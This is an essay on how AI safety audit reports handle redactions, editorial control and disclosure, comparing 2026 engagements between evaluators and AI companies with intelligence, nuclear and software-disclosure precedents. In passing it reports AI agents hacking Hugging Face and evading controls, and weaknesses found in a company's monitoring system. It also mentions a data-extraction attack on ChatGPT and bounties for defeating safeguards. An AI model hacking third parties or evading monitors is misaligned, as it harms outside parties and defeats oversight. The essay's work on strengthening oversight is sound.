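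Requiring companies to announce their audits might make them less willing to volunteer for one. A company that expects bad results might never start an audit that it can't abandon without the public knowing, and so miss the chance to find and fix flaws. This is a serious drawback while audits remain voluntary. The argument for compulsory announcements is much stronger once the law requires the audits themselves.

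A report should also list any access the auditor requested but didn't get. The auditor can usually describe it in general terms, such as "records of security incidents since January", without revealing anything hazardous. If a refusal was serious enough to affect the conclusion, the auditor has to change the verdict as well.

A public audit report should say whether its redactions matter to the conclusion, as the statement METR published with its spring risk report did. Noting only that the company removed something isn't enough. In the earlier case, half of the adverse reports read as clean after redaction. If companies also removed harmless trade secrets from half of the 800 reports that really were clean, 500 redacted reports would look clean, and 100 of the systems they covered, or 20%, would have a deficiency. That is the same chance as before the audit, so readers would learn nothing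 from one of these reports about whether the system had a deficiency. Auditors could mark the 100 reports from which a company had removed something important to the conclusion, without revealing what it had removed. Readers would then know that the chance of a deficiency was 80% for those reports and 5% for the other 400.

Finally, an AI audit report needs to state what would make its findings expire. Financial accounts cover a period that has ended, but a company can change an AI system the day after an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. A finding about a monitor might lapse when the company changes the monitor or gives its AI agents new tools. Outsiders often can't see such changes, so the audit contract should require the company to report them to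 the auditor, who should then announce that the finding has lapsed. A fixed end date would also help if the company fails to report a change.

### Does a short verdict invite too much trust?

A standardised summary might make matters worse if people remember only the word "audited". Accountants have worried about this since at least 1974, when Carl Liggio, an accounting firm's lawyer, described an "expectation gap" between what auditors expect of themselves and what users of accounts expect of them. ACCA, an international accountants' association, surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries for *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019). Only 34% correctly identified what an auditor does, and 55% agreed that companies wouldn't fail if auditors did their job properly. The first figure may exaggerate the public's ignorance, because the correct answer (auditors give an opinion on whether the accounts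 are fair) looked a lot like a wrong one (auditors verify that the accounts are accurate). The second is harder to dismiss, and people who think this way about accounts could easily take a clean AI audit as a promise that there will be no accident.

Weaker audits seem especially prone to this. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) showed a fictional electronics company's statement about its water use to 117 MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, and 110 experienced auditors. An accompanying auditor's report gave either "limited" assurance or the stronger "reasonable" assurance. The students were less confident in the statement when the assurance was limited, but still more confident than the auditors. With reasonable assurance, the two groups didn't differ significantly.

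The statistical evidence for this pattern isn't very strong, and the professionals whose confidence serves as the benchmark could be wrong too. But the experiment may understate the problem, because participants had to answer questions about the report correctly before continuing, and few real readers are made to pay that much attention. This pattern is a bad sign for AI auditing, where most work so far resembles limited assurance.

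Adding more detail to an audit report may not help readers much. In an experiment described in *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures*, people read an assurance report on a company's greenhouse gas emissions. Some versions listed a procedure that is essential for reasonable assurance, and others stated that the auditor hadn't carried it out. Readers' confidence didn't differ significantly between these versions.

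Hiding the verdict in a long report would probably be worse, since most people would then get it from the company's press office. ACCA warns that some accountants have used the public's misunderstanding as an excuse to resist change. If people want AI auditors to detect deliberate deception, the answer may be to pay for audits that can.

An audit's verdict should include the audit's main limits. For example, an auditor could write: "In three weeks of testing in May, we did not get the model to produce a working cyberattack. The company refused to show us its training records. This finding lapses when the company next updates the model." That is still short enough for a newspaper to print, and it is harder to mistake for a safety certificate than "passed a Level 1 audit". Some readers will still skip the sentence about the missing records, so if those records could have changed the conclusion,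 the auditor should give no opinion, as an accountant ordinarily would.

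## Who controls what AI evaluators publish today?

An auditor's contract can forbid it from publishing the most important sentence of its verdict, even if the verdict is careful and states its limits. Five engagements from 2026 show how much these contracts vary, even between the same organisations in a single summer.

METR published its Frontier Risk Report on four companies in May and an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. In August METR and Redwood Research reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In October the two groups published a summary of their three-week embedded pilot at OpenAI, which tested the company's monitoring system. In November Apollo Research announced its own pilot inside OpenAI. In all four finished engagements, the evaluators found misbehaviour or weaknesses that the public had good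 reason to hear about.

| Engagement | Who approves the text | What the company may redact | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | Silent exit | Who gets the full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | METR | Its own non-public information | Yes | Yes, until the company approves its information for use | Each company gets a private report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation (June) | OpenAI | Informally, confidential material; legally, any conclusion about risk based on non-public information | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
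| Hugging Face investigation (August) | Unclear; the evaluators made edits after OpenAI's feedback | Non-public information | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Embedded pilot (October) | Unclear; the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | No | Unclear | OpenAI (61 pages) |
| Apollo's pilot (November) | Apollo, subject to redactions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, and their effect on the conclusions | No, because both sides announced the pilot at the outset | Unclear |

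### Approving the text or approving the facts

OpenAI had the most control over the June evaluation. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Both sides understood informally that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But METR told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and cautioned them not to mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight. An informal understanding like this is most likely to fail when a finding is bad enough that the company considers enforcing the contract.

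The Frontier Risk Report had better terms. The companies couldn't veto the text, but each decided which of its non-public information METR could include, and could insist on anonymity for the rest. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

A company that can remove facts from an auditor's report, but not conclusions, can still weaken a finding badly. Suppose an auditor learns that a developer left its monitor off for nine days, and concludes that the monitoring is unreliable. If the developer removes the lapse from the report, the auditor has to either publish the conclusion without that evidence or soften it. If the report instead describes the lapse but attributes it to "one developer", readers learn about a risk in the industry but can't hold anyone responsible, and the other companies share the suspicion.

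OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report on the August investigation. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said that, apart from the redactions, it lost nothing important to their conclusions. Some of these edits were probably improvements, since a company can often spot a confusing passage about its own systems. But emphasis affects what readers remember, and a journalist with an hour to write a story may never reach a serious finding on page 30. METR and Redwood helped by disclosing the edits, which a statement about redactions alone wouldn't have covered.

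### Disclosing the redactions

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on the Hugging Face incident, opens with a redaction statement like the one in the spring risk report. In the embedded pilot, METR and Redwood had no right to disclose redactions independently.

The same two groups dealt with the same company that summer, so general mistrust of the evaluators can't easily explain the difference, but the subject might. An account of an attack that is already over is less useful to attackers than a list of ways to evade a monitor that is still in use. That is a good reason to remove more from the public version, but it hardly justifies stopping the evaluators from saying whether the cuts mattered, because a one-line statement would tell an attacker almost nothing about the monitor.

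UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that METR and Redwood said they designed the pilot to find out what deep access for outsiders could look like, not to give the public full transparency about the system. A company may agree more readily to a first experiment that won't produce a detailed public report, but readers of the summary can't tell how much it leaves out.

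Evaluators can also tell readers which of their conclusions rest on secret evidence. METR read a version of Anthropic's February risk report that included five passages missing from the public version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to indicate every place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. Outsiders can then check the rest of the argument and know where they have to take METR's word.

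Apollo negotiated more freedom to discuss redactions than METR and Redwood had in the embedded pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's announcement that it will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on testing, internal use and whether anyone could detect a model working against its developers. Each will list the questions that Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

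The rule for interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that her team skipped a safety check to meet a deadline, Apollo would need other evidence that the check was skipped or formal confirmation from OpenAI. This protects OpenAI against rumours and mistaken claims. But people often mention a problem in conversation because nobody wrote it down, and then the company decides whether the public hears about it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

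### Leaving without a trace

Any company in METR's pilot for the Frontier Risk Report could have left silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. The report names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers can't tell whether METR never asked xAI, for example, or whether xAI declined or joined and then left. There is no public sign that any company left silently, but a silent exit wouldn't leave one. METR did disclose the option, so readers know not to infer much from a company's absence.

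OpenAI named its November evaluators at the outset, which made it much harder for an unpublished report to go unnoticed. If Apollo's two reports never appear, people will ask why.

### What METR chose to leave out

A redaction statement covers only material that a company removed, not material that the evaluator decided not to write. METR has been unusually frank about the second kind of omission.

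METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and it acknowledged that this had influenced the Frontier Risk Report. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

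METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. The companies removed several interesting details that supported key claims, but METR didn't qualify its redaction statement to reflect these removals. The details might still have mattered to readers, because a description of one agent evading controls is harder to forget than a general claim that agents sometimes do.

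Some of METR's restraint is ordinary good practice, because careful authors drop claims they can't defend. It is hard to know, perhaps even for METR, whether it would have worked harder to make those claims defensible if it hadn't needed the companies to invite it back.

The decision to avoid comparisons is more troubling for the public, because a customer or legislator would want to know which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards. METR could reply that a ranking might punish the company that had been most candid about its problems. That defence is reasonable for a voluntary pilot, but it would be much weaker if every company had to answer the same questions.

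Reuters reported that in the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood worried about deterring developers from bringing in outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

This worry is partly for the public, which may end up knowing less if a harsh report persuades the next company to investigate itself in private. But the argument has no obvious limit. Companies are most tempted to keep outsiders away after the worst incidents, so evaluators who followed it would write their gentlest reports about those incidents.

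### The promises of September and the talks of October

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more than they had been getting. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators access similar to an employee's.

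Evaluators soon set out what they thought these promises required. On 18 September, an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), appeared with more than 100 signatures, a number that later passed 200. It asks companies to:

- use independent evaluators that have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest;
- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff;
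- allow transparency about methods, findings, access and terms, and direct communication with the board;
- protect evaluators from retaliation over unflattering conclusions;
- give them access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

The letter would still let companies redact material for a limited time to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. It cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, as an example of the rules it calls for, and links to early adoption by METR, SecureBio and Transluce. METR's example is the Frontier Risk Report, the one with the silent exit. The letter doesn't mention silent exits, but its demand for openness about terms would at least require an evaluator to disclose one, as METR did.

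Many of the signatories work for evaluators, so they have an interest in these conditions. But their position isn't extreme. The letter lists intellectual property as a valid reason for secrecy, so the signatories and the companies agree that some trade secrets should stay secret. The hard questions are who decides whether a particular fact is a critical secret, and how long it stays one.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

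These sources were anonymous, and both companies objected to the description. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, which confirms part of what the sources said.

OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Some of its engagements had different terms. OpenAI had approval over METR's whole post in June. Nine days after Reuters published OpenAI's reply, METR and Redwood released their summary of the embedded pilot, whose redactions they couldn't independently disclose. The reply may have described the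 terms OpenAI intended to offer from then on, and Apollo's terms do fit that description.

Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies usually impose such clauses on the firms they work with. But nearly everything an evaluator learns in an audit may count as confidential, in which case the clause lets the company block publication of most of the findings.

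### Anthropic's three tiers

METR proposed on 14 October that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. The next day Anthropic announced a three-tier system for evaluators, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

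METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to Anthropic's post, quoted in Spanish in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

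METR's new rights to publish are stronger on paper than those in any of the five engagements. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous, because Anthropic chooses who reaches its top tier, whereas banks don't choose their examiners.

Some early evidence suggests that METR can publish unwelcome findings. On 20 October and 5 November, it released reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that a METR estimate from about that time contradicts Anthropic's account of how much its models speed up its research. If he is right, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a question that matters to both. But one disagreement can't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a product launch.

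In the lowest tier, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterward. Caution makes sense in biology, but narrow redactions could remove the hazard. Requiring approval for the whole review also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting the company, because it could lose the chance of more access and wider rights.

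Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, but it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. In October, Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty therefore probably needs Anthropic's approval to publish, at least at first, although Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports.

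### OpenAI's four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. Calling all four engagements independent assessments hides large differences between them.

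Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, would create a security risk or is valuable intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data just because the data could look bad. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

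METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. A second, broader assessment would examine OpenAI's monitoring, but it still depends on an agreement about scope.

Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. It won't be able to publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because outsiders can't test those models themselves.

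Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and it will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve training. It also plans to publish some of what it learns. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an audit.

Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers Thezvi says OpenAI had recently fired. Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking his colleagues why there was any negotiation, since Altman had already promised employee-like access.

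The company has just fired the researcher, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the published terms support what he says about access, since employees don't normally need a contract to establish which colleagues they can talk to. OpenAI has moved further on publication by letting Apollo discuss redactions openly, which METR and Redwood couldn't do after the embedded pilot.

### Do the companies' reasons justify their terms?

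Anthropic and OpenAI fear that an evaluator working inside one company will carry its secrets to another. The fear is reasonable, since METR works with both. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes limiting how much any one person could leak by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to visible only to certain staff. Precautions can fail, though. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had earlier that year stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believed they hadn't reached anything sensitive.

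Control over reports does little to stop an evaluator from passing a training method to a rival, since the evaluator wouldn't do it through a public report. Rules about people and equipment, like the requirements for escorts and company devices in the embedded pilot, are much better suited to preventing such leaks.

According to one of Reuters's sources, the companies have also discussed having their employees observe evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observation could make staff less willing to speak frankly. The ban could be manageable if it applied only to individuals. If it applied to organisations, METR might have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and with so few qualified evaluators, auditing one company could leave another without an audit. METR's November agreement with OpenAI, a month after Anthropic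 gave METR's staff desks, suggests that neither company insisted on so broad a ban.

Protecting customer data is a much smaller problem. Anthropic shares none of it with METR, and the Forum accepts an exception for it in its letter, so it can't explain why a company would want to approve a whole report.

Preventing evaluators from accidentally publishing trade secrets is a better reason for review, and METR itself considers it very reasonable for developers to check a report for them. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk can lead to arguments and redactions. The companies also have a strong reason to dislike a damaging report even if it contains no secrets, since Reuters notes that they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations and may soon sell shares to the public.

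### Does control of access give control of findings?

Evaluators argue that a company can influence a report without editing it if the company controls what the evaluator sees and whether the evaluator is allowed back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

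The Hugging Face investigation supports the first half of the argument. OpenAI and the evaluators planned two days on site, but the work took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they could have written an honest report based on incomplete evidence, and OpenAI would not have needed to redact anything. However, OpenAI did let them return and gave them the missing transcripts, which a company determined to control the findings could have refused to do.

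The June evaluation also complicates the evaluators' argument, because it shows that a company with a veto doesn't always suppress bad news. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, yet it approved a post that criticised its model partly on the basis of incidents OpenAI itself had reported to METR.

But published reports are a biased sample. The June post is public because OpenAI approved it. If another company had blocked a report with worse findings under a similar agreement, its evaluator might not be allowed to say so. The published reports therefore probably make the system look more tolerant than it is.

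The Frontier Risk Report is the best evidence that evaluators' need for access to companies can limit what they publish. METR had the final say over the text but still held back because it wanted to keep its relationships with the companies. A better contract wouldn't have changed that, and more money wouldn't necessarily have either. METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but no donor can grant access to OpenAI's transcripts.

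Anthropic's October terms give METR more freedom to object, because METR can tell the public that a redaction was unjustified. METR still can't make Anthropic restore the missing passage, and readers who haven't seen the passage can't tell which of them is right.

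## How should a dispute over withheld findings be settled?

When an evaluator and a company disagree about a redaction, a third party has to read the passage and decide whether to publish it. The published terms of the 2026 engagements don't provide for one. Intelligence oversight, nuclear inspection, software security and biology have all had to settle similar disputes, and their experience shows which rules work when one side strongly wants to keep something secret.

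### The committee that oversees British intelligence

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of nine members from both houses of Parliament, oversees MI5, MI6, the eavesdropping agency GCHQ and related parts of government. Its members read highly classified material. Before the committee publishes a report, the agencies check the facts. They can correct a figure but can't change an opinion or conclusion. They then ask for redactions, and for each one they must show what harm publication would do. If the committee refuses a request and the agency still expects serious damage to national security, the head of the agency must argue the case to the committee in person. That probably discourages weak requests, because agency heads would rather not spend their time defending them.

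The report then goes to the Prime Minister. Under section 3 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the committee must exclude anything that the Prime Minister, after consulting it, considers prejudicial to the agencies' continuing work. The Prime Minister therefore makes the final decision on what to withhold, but the government can't hide that something is missing, because each report must state whether the committee has excluded anything for this reason. The committee can also put the excluded matter in a separate report to the Prime Minister, who has the power to act on it.

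The Intelligence and Security Committee marks every gap in its published text with three asterisks. According to its *Annual Report 2019–2021* (2021), the published version is otherwise the same as the classified one. Readers can see where each gap falls and question any that seem unjustified, such as one in a paragraph about office space. They can't do this with the public summary of METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, because it is a separate text with no visible gaps.

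The Act sets no deadline for the Prime Minister, so the committee relies on a convention that the reply will come within ten working days. It sent Boris Johnson a report on the threat from Russia on 17 October 2019 and announced that it expected to publish "imminently" (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2019). Johnson gave his confirmation on 13 December, 43 days after the ten working days had run out and one day after a general election. By then the committee no longer existed, because its members lose their posts when Parliament dissolves. Parliament did not appoint a new committee until July 2020. The new committee published the report on 21 July, nine months after the old one had finished it.

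The Russia report found that the government had, until recently, badly underestimated the response that the Russian threat required. LSE's *The delayed publication of the Russia Report demonstrates why reform is needed* explains that the Prime Minister couldn't remove a passage for being politically embarrassing, but he did control when the report was published. Whatever Johnson's reasons were, he kept the whole report from voters without having to argue that any sentence in it was dangerous. The committee still depends on the convention for a prompt reply, and when it finished a report on Iran in March 2025, it could only request one within ten days (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025).

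In 2026 the Intelligence and Security Committee got more power in one unusual case. The House of Commons passed a Humble Address, a motion that demands papers from the government, about Lord Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to the United States. Papers that might harm national security or international relations would go to the committee. The government and the committee disagreed about who would have the final say over these papers, until officials conceded in writing on 26 February that nobody in government, including the Prime Minister, could overrule a decision to publish. The committee's *Press Notice* (2026) made the concession public the same day. On 5 March the committee considered its first document and approved the one redaction in it. It announced this decision and the reason for it without revealing what the passage said.

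The committee finished its review on 28 April after what its chairman called "another five-hour meeting" (*Lord Mandelson Humble Address*, 2026, in Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record). In May it announced final decisions on 337 documents. But the government was also removing material on other grounds, such as personal data and the identities of junior civil servants. Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog* reports that the committee thought the motion didn't allow this and that the government was doing it "far too broadly". The committee's deputy chairman told the Commons that the government also meant to withhold some documents altogether (*Lord Mandelson*, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

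Some of these redactions were probably harmless, since few readers need a junior official's email address. But the committee had the final say only on papers that the government referred to it. By June a minister was thanking it for its "assistance with the review process", in a written answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces. Similarly, if a reviewer could rule only on hazardous information, an AI company could avoid review by calling a disputed passage a trade secret. The same reviewer should therefore hear disputes on every ground.

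### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it publishes much less than the British committee. Its standard agreement with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons requires it to protect industrial secrets and other confidential information. The agency can share specific findings with its 35-country Board of Governors and with staff who need them. It can't publish even summary figures about a country's nuclear material without a Board decision and that country's consent.

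The IAEA gives each inspected country the results of its own inspections. Its Board receives a detailed annual report on all countries, plus separate reports on difficult cases such as Iran. The public gets an annual statement with two main types of conclusion. For some countries, the IAEA concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For others, it concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which doesn't rule out a secret stockpile.

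The International Atomic Energy Agency's reports on Iran often don't stay confidential. Journalists usually obtain them soon after the agency's Board of Governors does, and the Board has released many of them itself. But the system never depended on the public to catch cheating, because the Board includes governments that deeply distrust Iran and have their own nuclear experts and intelligence services. In 2005 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and the next year it reported the case to the UN Security Council. A restricted report can have consequences if some of its readers are competent, suspicious and able to act.

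After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took its website offline and removed many documents. In 2004 it stopped publishing the findings of its security inspections at nuclear power plants. People living near a reactor could still read about a faulty pump, but could no longer learn whether inspectors had found a serious weakness in the plant's security.

In 2006 the Commission partly reversed this policy and began to publish the cover letters of security inspection reports. Each letter shows whether the inspectors found a deficiency and roughly how serious it was, but doesn't describe it. Plants have to correct a deficiency, or put temporary protection in place, before the inspectors leave, so the letter is of little use to an attacker. Congress also required an annual public report, which includes overall results from exercises in which mock attackers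 try to reach a reactor's vital equipment. The Commission could probably have published this much all along, but it had withheld a whole category of findings without setting a date to reconsider, so the public had to wait until it chose to do so.

### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software may want to warn its users while the company wants to delay the warning, perhaps indefinitely. Coordinated disclosure settles this with a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sends the vendor a detailed description and gives it 90 days. According to Google Project Zero (2019), if the vendor releases a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, which gives users a chance to install it. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline. American regulators similarly threaten to publish audit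 firms' defects if the firms don't correct them.

With a deadline, nobody has to judge whether the vendor's reasons for delay are good. But Project Zero will sometimes publish a flaw that nobody has fixed, which helps attackers. It accepts this because vendors work faster when they know the date won't move.

In July 2025 Project Zero added an earlier step, which Willis (2025) announced as a trial. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but discloses nothing about the flaw itself. In early November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed reports that the team had sent to Apple on 30 October about image-handling code, among other things, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The public can see from this when to expect an explanation, and the only thing it reveals to attackers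 is that Apple's image code has a flaw, which they could have guessed.

Google Project Zero keeps a flaw on its public list of open reports until the vendor fixes it, declines to fix it or says that the software is working as intended. By 17 March 2026, its *Reporting Transparency 2025* showed no reports from 2025 still open.

The security expert Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about early announcements, and described Google's Project Zero team as "pushing the envelope" in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). A bare notice doesn't distinguish a trivial flaw from a disastrous one, so readers may panic or learn to ignore all such notices. The nuclear regulator's letters are better here because they give a rough severity.

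Researchers have already used a 90-day deadline for disclosing a flaw in an AI model. In 2023 a group found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The group told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November. OpenAI could block that request on its own servers, but the researchers warned that this wouldn't fix the underlying problem, which was that the model had memorised the text.

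Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). People who find flaws in general-purpose AI would report them on a standard form, so that a developer could reproduce the problem and judge its severity. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A coordination centre, like those that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* suggests, would pass reports on to every developer that might be affected.

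AI developers have only partly adopted coordinated disclosure. Some pay outsiders who find general ways around their safeguards, which gives researchers permission to look and a place to send what they find. But these programmes can leave the company in control of publication. When OpenAI offered a reward in 2025 for defeating its biological safeguards, participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings. Confidentiality may be sensible for biology, but this arrangement lacks the fixed publication date that makes coordinated disclosure effective.

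### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have had it. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*, and the US government asked its biosecurity advisory board to review both.

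In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the journals were willing to comply if the government created a way for scientists and health officials with a real need to get the missing details.

No such channel existed, and nobody managed to build one in time. Building one would have required deciding who qualified, including in countries with poor relations with the United States, and how to stop recipients from passing the details on. American policy since the 1980s had generally treated government-funded research as either classified or open, so officials had few established ways to restrict research without classifying it. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting concluded that restricted sharing wouldn't be practical soon and favoured full publication after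 a delay.

The board met again in March to consider revised versions of the papers. This time it voted to support publishing both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised text made clear that the ferrets infected through the air hadn't died, and the board heard that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains in birds. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

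New evidence was a good reason to change the advice, but the board's first choice was also no longer available because the channel it required did not exist. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. Whether or not he was right, a panel that hears mostly from one side can reach a bad decision even if it reads all of the disputed text.

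### A redaction procedure for AI audits

An AI audit contract, or a law, could combine rules from all four fields. It should list the permitted grounds for redaction before the audit starts, and exclude embarrassment, legal liability and the share price. Each ground needs its own test, and its own expiry date because some reasons for secrecy last longer than others.

| Ground | What the party asking for the redaction must show | When the redaction ends |
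|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or similar mass harm | The passage would give a capable reader useful help that is hard to find elsewhere | No automatic end; the reviewer reconsiders every year |
| Weakness in a safeguard or in security | An attacker could use the passage before a repair | 30 days after the auditor confirms the repair, or after 90 days without one, unless the reviewer extends it |
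| Trade secret | A competitor could copy something specific and valuable | After 12 months, unless the company gives fresh reasons |
| Personal data | The passage identifies somebody whose identity doesn't matter to the finding | No automatic end |

The 90-day and 30-day periods come from Project Zero, and the 12-month period is a guess at how long a secret stays valuable in a fast-moving industry. The reviewer will need the power to extend these periods mainly for open-weight models, because copies already downloaded never get the fix.

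The auditor sends a draft to the company and a full copy to the regulator or another recipient named in advance. This avoids the flu researchers' problem, in which everyone agreed that some people should see the details but had no way to deliver them. The company then has 14 days to propose redactions. For each one, it states in writing the grounds, the harm it expects and why vaguer wording wouldn't prevent that harm. If it misses the deadline, it loses the right to object on commercial grounds. Even if the company doesn't respond, the auditor must still remove personal data and hazardous information, such as instructions for a weapon, before publication.

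If the auditor contests a redaction, an independent reviewer has 14 days to decide. The reviewer reads the full report and can examine the evidence. Both sides make their case, and a specialist who works for neither side advises the reviewer on biology or security. The reviewer can restore the passage, leave it out or write a replacement. Neither side can appoint or dismiss the reviewer alone. Two weeks should be enough for one report, because the British committee reviewed the Mandelson papers in about eight weeks.

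Either side can appeal the reviewer's ruling to a small panel within seven days, and the panel has 30 days to decide. The disputed passage stays unpublished in the meantime because nobody can reverse a publication. If the panel misses its deadline, the reviewer's ruling takes effect, unless the reviewer has accepted that the passage could help with weapons. In that case, it stays unpublished until the panel rules.

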